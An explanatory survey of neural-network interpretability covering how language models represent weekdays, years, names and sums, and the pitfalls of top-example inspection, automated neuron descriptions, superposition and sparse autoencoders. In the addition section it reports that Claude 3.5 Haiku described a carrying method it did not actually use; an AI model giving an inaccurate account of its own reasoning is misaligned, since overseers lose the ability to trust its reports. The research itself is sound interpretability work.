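If the weekdays lie on a continuous circle, the points between Monday and Tuesday should have a meaning too. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay a little towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" a little towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea in three models, mainly Llama 3.1 8B, and found that such shifts mean very little.

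They gave the model sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]" for 22 clock times. The time of day moved the activation around the weekday circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are between 44 and 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. They then used sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation along the circle towards the next day. The predicted hour hardly changed. It changed by one to two hours when they instead pushed along the direction that separates early times from late ones, which lies outside the plane of the circle. So Llama does have a code for the time of day, but it lies almost at right angles to the one for the weekday.

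Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle in equal steps and observed the effect on later layers. Near each weekday the steps had little effect, but between two weekdays the model's behaviour changed quickly. In tens of thousands of excerpts of ordinary web text that end in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with almost nothing in between. Weekdays are therefore closer to seven separate states than to the character count in Haiku, where every value from 1 to 150 is a real count. This doesn't mean that the model has one neuron for each day, because the states are still points in a space that many neurons write to.

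### A year, or just four digits?

*The Other Mind* (2025) found that, across ten models, early layers represent a year mainly by its size as a number, and deeper layers add its distance from a reference time. In some models, both codes were about equally strong by the final layers. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the distance code came to suppress the size code. A "year unit" in layer 3 might therefore track a different property from one in layer 25, and only the later one would have much to do with time.

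The small subspace where van Adrichem and colleagues located the year that sets verb tense shows the same ambiguity. They swapped its contents between prompts in OLMo2-7B, an open model, to see whether the tense followed. Contents taken from phrases without a year, such as "In summary there", didn't work. But contents taken from four-digit numbers that weren't used as years did, with over 90% success in the early layers. In those layers, at least, a number only has to look like a year to set the tense. The punctuation unit in the character-level LSTM has the same problem, and comparing "in 1921." with "owed $1921." would have tested for it.

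### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. This neuron adds "John" to the residual stream when the prompt calls for the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it calls for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not mention John.

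The description comes from a database covering every neuron in the model, which Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) present in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They trained another language model to write descriptions from examples of text that activate a neuron. By their automatic measures, the descriptions are about as good as a human expert's. The method misses "John" because the neuron is active one token before that word appears. The text up to that point may be about passwords or about the New Testament, so a reader of the examples sees two unrelated subjects. The examples don't show the neuron's output vector, which contains what the two subjects have in common.

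One way to see the output is to multiply the neuron's vector $v_i$ by the matrix $W_U$ that turns the residual stream into logits:

$$\ell = W_U\, v_i$$

The largest entries of $\ell$ belong to the tokens that the neuron promotes directly. Hanna and colleagues read their GPT-2 neurons this way. This method works best in late layers such as this one, because few later layers could change the result.

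With neuron 2760 there is another trap. Neurons in Llama multiply two numbers, a gate and a second signal:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $g_i \cdot x$ is 3, the gate is open and its factor is 2.86. If it is −3, the gate is nearly closed and its factor is −0.14. When the second signal is −2, the activation is −5.7 with the gate open and only 0.3 with it nearly closed. According to Shone and Dunlap, neuron 2760 has an open gate only when its activation is negative, so it then adds its output vector with the sign reversed. Someone who read the vector without checking the sign would wrongly conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

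The published example covers only two facts and doesn't show that the neuron is the only source of "John" in either. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

Other units respond to the name after it appears. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, lists one at layer 11 of the same model that is active on "John" and variants such as "Johnson" in lists of names. It lists another at layer 24 of the untuned version for references to "John" in various contexts. Both are sparse autoencoder features, although the layer 11 feature is described as a neuron in its automatically generated text. Searching for a John unit by the contexts that activate each unit most strongly would find these two but miss neuron 2760.

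Neuron 2760 is not a unit for a person, because it groups the apostle with the software, which share only a word. In the experiment that followed "Diana, Princess of Wales" through Vicuna, a particular person became recognisable only in the sixth layer, and the researchers needed the whole vector to see it.

Place names can have neurons of this kind too. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) list a "Colorado" neuron in a Qwen model that occasionally has another function, which they label "Tornado". Both words end in "ado", so the overlap may again come from spelling rather than meaning.

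None of these cases shows a unit that stands for names as a class. Such a neuron would raise the probabilities of "Mary" and "Elias" as well as "John" wherever a name should come next, and have no effect on them elsewhere. The natural test is to add up the probabilities of a few thousand first names before and after switching the neuron off, in sentences such as "Her brother was called" and "Her brother was tall".

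### Adding 36 and 59

The answer to a sum such as 36 + 59 depends on both numbers, and there are far too many pairs for each to have its own neuron. Engels and colleagues summarise earlier work on GPT-2 and GPT-J as finding that models copy the relevant numbers to the last token before the answer, where later MLP layers do the computation. More recent studies have looked at what those layers do.

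Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent a number $n$ roughly as a helix, with one part that grows with $n$ and several circles of different periods $T$:

$$n \mapsto \left(n,\ \cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \dots\right), \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle. Two of the circles are enough to follow the example:

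| | Circle with period 100 | Circle with period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 129.6° | 216° |
| 59 | 212.4° | 324° |
| sum of the angles | 342° | 540°, which is 180° |
| angle for each step of 1 | 3.6° | 36° |

Suppose the model can read each angle only to within 10 degrees. An angle of 342° on the large circle then means the number is between 92 and 98. An angle of 180° on the small circle means it ends in 5, because the neighbouring digits are 36 degrees away. Only 95 fits both. Neither circle is enough on its own at this precision, since the large one leaves several possible numbers, and 85 and 95 have the same angle on the small one.

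Angles aren't directly available to the network, which has only the sines and cosines, so adding them takes products:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

For the last digits of 36 and 59, this is $(-0.81)(0.81) - (-0.59)(-0.59) \approx -1$, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the representations of the two numbers and of their sum but did not establish exactly how the neurons compute these products.

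Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) started from the neurons instead, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They found that the important ones act as partial rules. One neuron might be active when the result lies in a certain range, and another when it has a certain remainder or last digit. Each then raises all the answers that fit its rule. Three invented rules of this type would handle the example like this:

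| Rule | 85 | 92 | 95 | 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the sum is between 88 and 98 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| the sum ends in 5 | yes | no | yes | no |
| the sum is odd | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Rules in favour | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The model answers 95 because it is the only number that satisfies every rule, although no single neuron stands for 95. This resembles how GPT-2 handles end years, where crude, fixed patterns add up to a precise result. It is also compatible with the helix. A neuron that takes its input from the circle with period 10 can easily respond to sums that end in 5, so the rules may use the circles as input.

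*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar split in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the same sum. It traces two paths through the model's features. One adds the numbers approximately and gets about 92. The other works like a small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95. The lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic, for instance when the model worked out the year in a journal citation from the volume number.

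When asked how it had got the answer, Haiku described the method taught in schools, which carries the 1 over to the tens. A reader who relied on this explanation would have looked for a unit that holds the carry, but the researchers found no carrying step.

The two paths should produce different errors. If the approximate path is off by more than 5, the answer should be wrong by a multiple of ten, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. If the last-digit path fails, the answer should be close but have the wrong last digit. A reader could therefore learn something about the mechanism from a collection of wrong sums that they can't learn from correct ones.

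### How far one unit goes

| What the model has to produce | What carries it | What one unit can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| the decade of a song or film (Gurnee and Tegmark) | a direction that some neurons share | moves the prediction earlier or later |
| an end year after the start year (Hanna and colleagues) | many neurons in several MLPs | one fixed pattern over the years |
| a weekday (Engels and colleagues) | seven positions in a plane | one coordinate, which confuses three pairs of days |
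| the word "John" (Shone and Dunlap) | one known neuron, probably among several | the whole word |
| a two-digit sum (Nikankin and colleagues) | many partial rules | a group of possible answers |

These differences arise largely because each neuron has a fixed output vector, which is enough to promote one token. "John" is a single token, so one neuron can supply it on its own. Choosing between singular and plural verbs is nearly as simple, and in some LSTMs the sign of a single unit was enough to determine the choice. A neuron can favor early or late decades by shifting the output in one direction, as long as the rest of the model supplies a starting point. An exact year or sum has to change with the input, so producing it takes a combination of neurons, however the model represents numbers.

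Tokenisation further limits what a single unit can stand for. Llama 3 splits 1732 into the tokens "173" and "2", so a neuron that supplied the final digit would look from its output vector like a neuron for 2, not for a year.

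## When do samples and top examples mislead?

The automatic description of Llama's "John" neuron misses the name because a model wrote the description from examples of text that activates the neuron. Other methods that rely on examples have similar limits, because generated samples and top contexts are small selections from a much larger body of text, and a pattern in the selection may be absent from the rest.

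| Source of error | What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| samples chosen because they are striking | rare output looks typical | set the number of samples in advance and count over all of them |
| temperature | low settings hide a dependence, high ones add accidents | read the probabilities at $T = 1$ |
| properties the model tracks but rarely shows | no sample contains them | score possible outputs directly, or train a probe |
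| properties that go together in a corpus | the label names the wrong one | write texts that separate them, and use several corpora |
| looking only at the strongest activations | the label fits only the top of the range | draw contexts from the whole range, and measure precision and recall |
| many units tested against many properties | some pairs match by chance | use a stricter threshold, retest on new text, and compare with a random network |

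### What samples leave out

If a network does something remarkable in 5% of its samples, a researcher who generates ten has a 40% chance of getting at least one remarkable sample to publish. The 2011 Wikipedia sample was selected in a similar way. A sample can also be unrepresentative without any selection, as the missile vocabulary in the 2013 sample shows.

Odd words need similar caution. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez suspected that "ouctromor" and some other invented words appeared only because the program happened to draw very improbable letters. So when they collected invented stems for their suffix test, they dropped any whose probability was more than one standard deviation below the average for real words. They applied the same limit to the probability of a space after the stem, which removed unfinished words such as "experimen". The same filters would work for odd names or dates.

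Temperature changes how often a property appears in samples. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a year has a 10% chance of coming next and a town has a 90% chance. At $T = 0.5$ the year's chance falls to 1.2%, and at $T = 2$ it rises to 25%. Two people who sampled the same model at these settings could easily disagree about whether it predicts a year there.

Even at $T = 1$, samples reveal little about what a model almost never writes. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom someone married. They drew 1,000 answers to each question. They also trained a linear probe, on separate questions, to recognise correct answers from the model's hidden state. For each question, they measured knowledge as

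$$K = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde a$, and $S$ is a score from either the probe or the model's output probabilities. $K$ is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

The probe's $K$ was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of any score based on output probabilities, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the correct answer never appeared in the 1,000 samples, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong answer. If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, the model probably gives it a probability below about 0.3%. Someone reading the samples would have concluded that the model had not stored the name. However, the probe shows only that the information is readable, and the model may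 not use it when it answers.

### Years and brackets in the same corpus

Wikipedia biographies usually open with a person's years of birth and death in brackets. Suppose that 70% of the year tokens in a corpus are inside brackets, compared with 5% of other tokens. A unit that tracks only whether a bracket is open will be active on years 14 times as often as on other tokens, so it will look like a year unit. The "punctuation unit" whose top contexts all follow years is similarly ambiguous.

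To correct the mistake, a researcher needs examples of years outside brackets and brackets without years. These should be written for the purpose or taken from another kind of text, because more text from Wikipedia would only reinforce the mistake.

### One unit with three descriptions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much a label can depend on the corpus. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018 to represent sentences, not to write them. The researchers gave it 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they saved the final layer's vector at the marker that opens the input. This vector has 768 entries, and many applications use it as a summary of the sentence. They call each entry a neuron,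 but the entries are part of the residual stream, not units inside a feed-forward block.

They then looked at the sentences with the highest activations. Unit 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in each dataset, but a different one each time:

| Dataset | What the printed top sentences have in common |
|---|---|
| Quora questions | they ask about the meaning of a song |
| Wikipedia passages | they begin with an exact date, such as "On 15 September 1940" |
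| online novels | someone takes an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had used only the Wikipedia passages would probably have called it a date unit.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Some sets contained a unit's top sentences. Others contained the top sentences along a random direction, which is a random mixture of all 768 units. The rest contained random sentences. Two people judged each set. They knew which dataset it came from, but not how the researchers had chosen its sentences.

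| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation of one unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| position along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| chance | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random mixtures of units produced patterns as often as single units did, so a pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is no evidence that the unit is special. At least one annotator also saw a pattern in 52% of the random sets of sentences. Patterns in the top sentences were somewhat stronger, covering about seven of the ten sentences on average, compared with five in the random sets. Across the four datasets, each unit had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

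Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. One is that each dataset occupies its own region of the space of possible vectors, and a simple classifier could tell from the vectors which dataset a sentence came from. If that space were a map, the Quora questions might lie in the west and the sentences from novels in the east, with a unit's activation measured by how far north a sentence lies. The northernmost questions and the northernmost sentences from novels needn't have anything else in common.

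This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. The second reason is that BERT places similar sentences close together, so a unit's top ten questions may share a topic simply because they are neighbours. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among a unit's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The two sets of distances overlapped more where the annotators had seen a pattern (0.026) than where they hadn't (0.010).

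The third reason is the annotators themselves. The most sceptical found 0.56 patterns per set and the most generous found 1.6.

A few unusual sentences also appear among the top examples for many units. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units, and the most unusual 1% of Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

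Some units do have a consistent relation to certain words, but the top ten sentences don't reveal it. The researchers sorted each dataset into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word's frequency steadily rose or fell from group to group. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of unit-word pairs. It happened for 23–30% of pairs in each dataset, and 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance.

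The annotation study used only five to eight sets of unit sentences from each dataset. It covered only BERT's final layer, although an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same pattern. Feed-forward neurons might have more stable meanings, because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. The researchers' advice to use several datasets is sensible for both kinds of unit.

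### Precision and recall of a unit

Even within one corpus, top contexts show only a small part of what a unit does. Suppose a unit is active on 50,000 of a million tokens. The text contains 20,000 date tokens, and the unit is active on 18,000 of them. As a date detector, it has

$$\text{recall} = \frac{18{,}000}{20{,}000} = 90\% \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{18{,}000}{50{,}000} = 36\%$$

The unit is clearly related to dates, which make up 2% of the text but 36% of the tokens that activate it. But its top twenty contexts may all be dates even though almost two-thirds of the tokens that activate it are something else.

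For example, suppose the activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 4 for dates and on 2 for everything else:

| Activation | Date tokens | Other tokens | Share that are dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 5 | 2,856 | 43 | 99% |
| 4 to 5 | 6,144 | 685 | 90% |
| 3 to 4 | 6,144 | 4,349 | 59% |
| 2 to 3 | 2,446 | 10,923 | 18% |
| below 2 | 410 | 16,000 | 2% |

The twenty strongest activations would be about 7 or higher, and all twenty would be on dates more than 99% of the time. A reader who instead took four contexts from each row would also see twenty contexts, but would notice by the third row that the label was too narrow.

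Even when a feature's top examples share a clear pattern, the feature can fail to activate on many similar texts. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 examples for each of about 2,000 sparse autoencoder features in a small Gemma model. They had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar texts for each feature and checked whether the new texts also activated it. Of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable, 82 were active on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

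Poor imitation wasn't the main reason texts failed to activate a feature. In a blinded check, people judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate the feature. Most features passed, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and many that weren't reliably active even on shortened versions of their own examples.

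### A hundred matches by chance

Testing many units against many properties produces false positives, as Sellam and colleagues warn. With 256 units, 40 properties and a 1% significance level, the expected number of matches by chance is

$$256 \times 40 \times 0.01 \approx 102$$

If the search finds 130 matches, most of them, about 102, are probably accidents. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. To keep the risk of even one false match at 5%, each pair would have to pass at a significance level of about 0.000005. Another remedy is to retest the matches on fresh text, where only about one of the accidents would pass again.

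Neither remedy separates years from brackets, because the two really are associated. A stricter threshold doesn't guarantee a useful match, since with a million tokens treated as independent, a correlation of only 0.005 would pass the corrected test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people because the analysis hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The 2025 paper deliberately repeats the mistake using a BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of its units correlated with sentiment at the 5% level. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations.

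But a probe could also predict sentiment from the random network to some extent, just as a classifier could detect full stops in the untrained translation network. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't solve this problem, so the paper recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the network and counting only what the trained one adds.

### Descriptions written by GPT-4

Large models have far too many neurons for people to read the top contexts of each. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, handed the job to GPT-4, which described all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL. The method has three steps:

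1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that activate the neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description.
2. GPT-4 receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at each token of a set of excerpts.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_t$ and the real ones $a_t$.

The result is the simulation score:

$$s = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

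A description that predicts the pattern of activation perfectly scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of the descriptions score poorly, although more than 1,000 reach 0.8. The summary also notes that the descriptions cover only what activates a neuron. A neuron that is active on full stops would get the same description whether it signals that a capital letter comes next or adds one to a count of sentences.

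*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and the researchers put these into sentences to see whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the description. The researchers checked the test sentences by hand and found errors in fewer than 5% of them.

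On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the examples that activated them fit the descriptions. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the description as a prediction of the neuron's activity. When a neuron is treated as a detector, like the date unit, the names are swapped. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 0.56 either way, compared with zero for randomly assigned descriptions.

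The errors include dates and names:

| Description | Active on | Not active on | Also active in |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | Wednesday | Thursday | a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
| four-digit years | 1959 | 2003 | a sentence about revamping a website |
| names of mathematicians, scientists and artists | Einstein | Stephen Hawking | a sentence about a software engineer |

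Among these 300 descriptions, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). Huang and colleagues trace this to the excerpts behind the score, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "year 2000 and 2001". The error shows only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance is

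$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

The other 99.5% of the time, the wrong description can get a perfect score.

They also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the output. In their example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" while some neurons are set to their activations from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the answer should change to 2001. On tasks such as naming capitals and changing verb tense, neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones. They did somewhat better on numbers. Neurons chosen because their activations correlated with the relevant words had a much larger effect, so the descriptions mostly missed better neurons.

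Some descriptions are too vague to test. For example, "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should be active on 1995. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to".

### How have the descriptions improved?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores used to judge explanations. They took units with known meanings and made the correct label too broad by adding random examples. A useful score should then fall. Correlation over evenly drawn text fell for more than 99% of the units. When half the text came from the strongest activations, as in the simulation score, correlation fell for only 60%. A score based on the strongest activations alone never fell, because the broader label still fits those examples. If a neuron is active on cats and dogs, for example, "animal" fits all of its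 top contexts as well as "pet" does.

Tests that use only newly written text have the opposite problem. They favour labels that are too narrow, because the new text covers only part of what a correct label includes. This may be one reason the feature labels that GPT-5 revised for Han and colleagues improved more on newly written text than on existing text.

Newer methods also show the describing model more varied examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 40 excerpts from across the activation range of each sparse autoencoder feature. They found that descriptions based only on top examples were often specific but missed the rest of the range. Drawing equally from each tenth of the range made some descriptions too broad to mean much.

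One score measures whether a language model can use a feature's description to tell excerpts that activate the feature from excerpts that don't. A second score measures whether the model can use the description to recognise which tokens in an excerpt activate the feature. A description that names the right word but ignores its context tends to do well on the second test and worse on the first, so comparing the two scores can reveal this mistake.

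Some features are easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 that makes the model write words about reputation, although no simple property of the input explains when it is active. The "John" neuron is similar. *Circuit Insights* (2025) summarises work in which descriptions improved when they covered both what activates a feature and which outputs it promotes.

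For units with several meanings, *Circuit Insights* describes a method that sorts examples from the top 1% of activations into five groups and describes each group separately. *NeuronScope* (2026) splits an initial broad description into parts, groups them by meaning and revises each one according to the neuron's measured activations. Grouping helps only if the examples include the other meanings. For the imaginary date unit, more than 90% of the examples in the top 1% would still be dates.

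### What inspection is good for

A search through coded properties can find only what someone thought to code. Few people would have listed "a break in a pattern" or "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" as properties to look for in GPT-2. Members of Bills and colleagues' team found neurons for both, and the person who noticed the "don't stop" neuron was also the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad. OpenAI says the team found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 hadn't understood. The search for positional neurons in OPT also began with a chance observation.

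Inspection also takes little effort. For a 128-unit network, twenty top contexts per unit come to 2,560 short excerpts, which one person could skim in a day. Sellam and colleagues calculate that all the activations of a network that size on 6.2 million characters take up 3.1 gigabytes. They also looked at the published code for statistical analyses of hidden units and found that each analysis took at least several hundred lines.

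Sellam and colleagues also plotted the activations of four units in a network that completes database queries. One unit's activation seemed to dip at every space, and another unit seemed active inside the words "FROM" and "table". They call these observations "simply guesses on a small string". But a researcher can code such a guess as a hypothesis and test it on all 1,152 test queries.

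## Is a single unit the right thing to interpret?

A test on a thousand strings can show that a unit's activation follows a property, but not that the unit is a better choice than some mixture of units. In BERT's final layer, random mixtures produced patterns as often as single units did. For reasons like this, most interpretability researchers preferred learned features to neurons for several years. In 2026, several groups argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

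### Could any mixture of units serve as well?

One objection to the readable cells that Karpathy and colleagues displayed in 2015 is purely mathematical. Let $h$ be the list of a layer's hidden units and $W$ the weights through which the next step reads them. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W h = (W R^{-1})(R h)$$

A network that stored $Rh$ and used the weights $WR^{-1}$ would pass on the same numbers as one that stored $h$ and used $W$, because $WR^{-1}Rh = Wh$. Yet each entry of $Rh$ is a mixture of all the original units. If a random mixture looks as meaningful as a single unit, then finding a meaning in a unit is weak evidence of how the network works.

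The usual reply is that the network applies a nonlinear function $\phi$ to each unit separately. The equation covers mixing after this step, but mixing before it changes the result. Take the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two units with inputs $(1, -1)$. Rotating by 45 degrees is a simple way to mix them:

| Order of operations | Result |
|---|---|
| ReLU, then rotation | (0.71, 0.71) |
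| rotation, then ReLU | (1.41, 0) |

This also favors keeping unrelated properties in separate units during training. Suppose a unit's input is $A - B$, where $A$ and $B$ are unrelated properties. When both are 1, the input is 0, and the unit's output doesn't show that $A$ was present. An LSTM also has a separate forget gate for each cell, so it handles the cells as separate quantities.

The reply gives a reason to treat units as special coordinates, but it doesn't guarantee that each one has a meaning people would recognise. In AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, units seem to be a poor choice for interpretation. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the network's units with its principal components, the mixtures of units along which the activations vary most. The components gave explanations that were more complete and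 easier to understand.

### A line through the whole state

Recurrent networks can also keep a simple quantity in a combination of units. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained LSTMs, GRUs and two other designs to classify reviews as positive or negative. The activations of single units looked inscrutable when plotted over a review, but two or three principal components accounted for about 90% of the variation in an LSTM's hidden state over 1,000 Yelp reviews. In an untrained copy, the variation was spread over many more components.

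The researchers then looked for fixed points, which are states that barely change when the network receives an empty input. If $F$ is one update of the network and $N$ the number of units, these are the states that bring

$$q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert h - F(h, 0)\rVert^2$$

almost to zero. For each network, they found about 500 such states, lying close to a single line. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end, and words such as "horrible" pushed it towards the other. Neutral words hardly moved it. The position on the line was therefore a running total of the review's sentiment.

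A running total is useful only if it lasts to the end of the review. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost linearly, and each pattern of displacement shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ with every word. Its time constant is $\tau = 1/|\ln|\lambda||$. The average Yelp review has about 175 words:

| Pattern | Time constant | $\lambda$ | Share left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| the slowest, along the line | about 1,000 words | 0.999 | 84% |
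| the next two | about 100 words | 0.99 | 17% |

The remaining patterns fade faster still, so only movement along the line reliably survives a whole review.

Such a network would look unreadable one unit at a time. If the line ran equally through 128 units, moving a distance of 1 along it would change each unit by only $1/\sqrt{128} \approx 0.09$, which other activity could hide. Adding up all 128 units with the right weights would recover the full distance. Plots can also miss units that follow the line moderately well, but scoring every unit would find them.

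The sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found may be a special case of the same arrangement, in which the line runs nearly parallel to one unit's axis. But their network learned to predict text, while Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained theirs on sentiment labels. Training a network to give one answer at the end of a review strongly favors keeping a single total.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

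A mixture is easy to read if the network stores fewer properties than it has units, but under the superposition hypothesis it stores more. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. In the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 entries, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$. Measuring one feature along its direction would therefore pick up about 1.6% of any other active feature.

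These small errors add up. If $k$ other features are active with equal strength and random signs, the typical total error is $\sqrt{k}/64$. That is 0.11 for 50 features and 0.49 for 1,000, compared with a signal of 1. Superposition therefore works only if few of the stored features are active at once.

A unit can respond to unrelated things without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes superposition as one possible explanation for polysemanticity, which is what researchers observe. Both units in the toy network with $u_1 = D + Q$ and $u_2 = D - Q$ were polysemantic, but the network stored only two properties in them. They were polysemantic because the directions for those properties weren't aligned with the units.

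Sparse autoencoders became the standard way to recover features from superposition. An autoencoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$ and then rebuilds the vector from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b) + c) \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b$$

In the basic version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero for any given input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that the method also found curve detectors in an image network that researchers had already studied neuron by neuron, filling gaps among the detectors visible in single neurons.

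But a sparse autoencoder is a second model, and it reproduces the first one imperfectly. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated the effect of replacing a language model's real activations at one layer with reconstructions from the best autoencoders of the time. The model's predictions usually became as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. *Methodological disaster zone* adds that autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts and steering models. Arora and colleagues list further problems, including one concept splitting into several features.

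### How few neurons does a prediction need?

If each prediction used most of a model's neurons, reading them one at a time would be hopeless. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with autoencoder features on the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are". They selected the most influential units from 300 pairs of sentences and then tested them on 40 new pairs. In the test, they kept a small circuit $C$ and set everything else of the same kind to its average. If $m$ is the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verbs, the circuit's faithfulness is

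$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ stands for a model with all these units at their averages. The same formula measures completeness when the researchers ablate the circuit and keep the rest. For instance, suppose $m$ is 4 in the intact model and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit that gives 3.8 when kept and leaves 0.2 when removed has a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.05. Perfect scores would be 1 and 0.

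Neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons partly because those studies used the output of the whole MLP block. Each entry of that output is a sum over thousands of neurons, and no nonlinear function acts on each entry separately, so the argument about mixtures applies in full. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the block instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

A better way of choosing neurons closed the remaining gap. The researchers scored each neuron by

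$$\Delta a_i \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Here $\Delta a_i$ is the change in activation when "parents" becomes "parent", and the derivative comes from a copy of the model with its nonlinear parts frozen into linear ones. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so neuron circuits were about as small as those made of autoencoder features. On a second task, which goes from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons each represented a single step, and changing them changed the answer.

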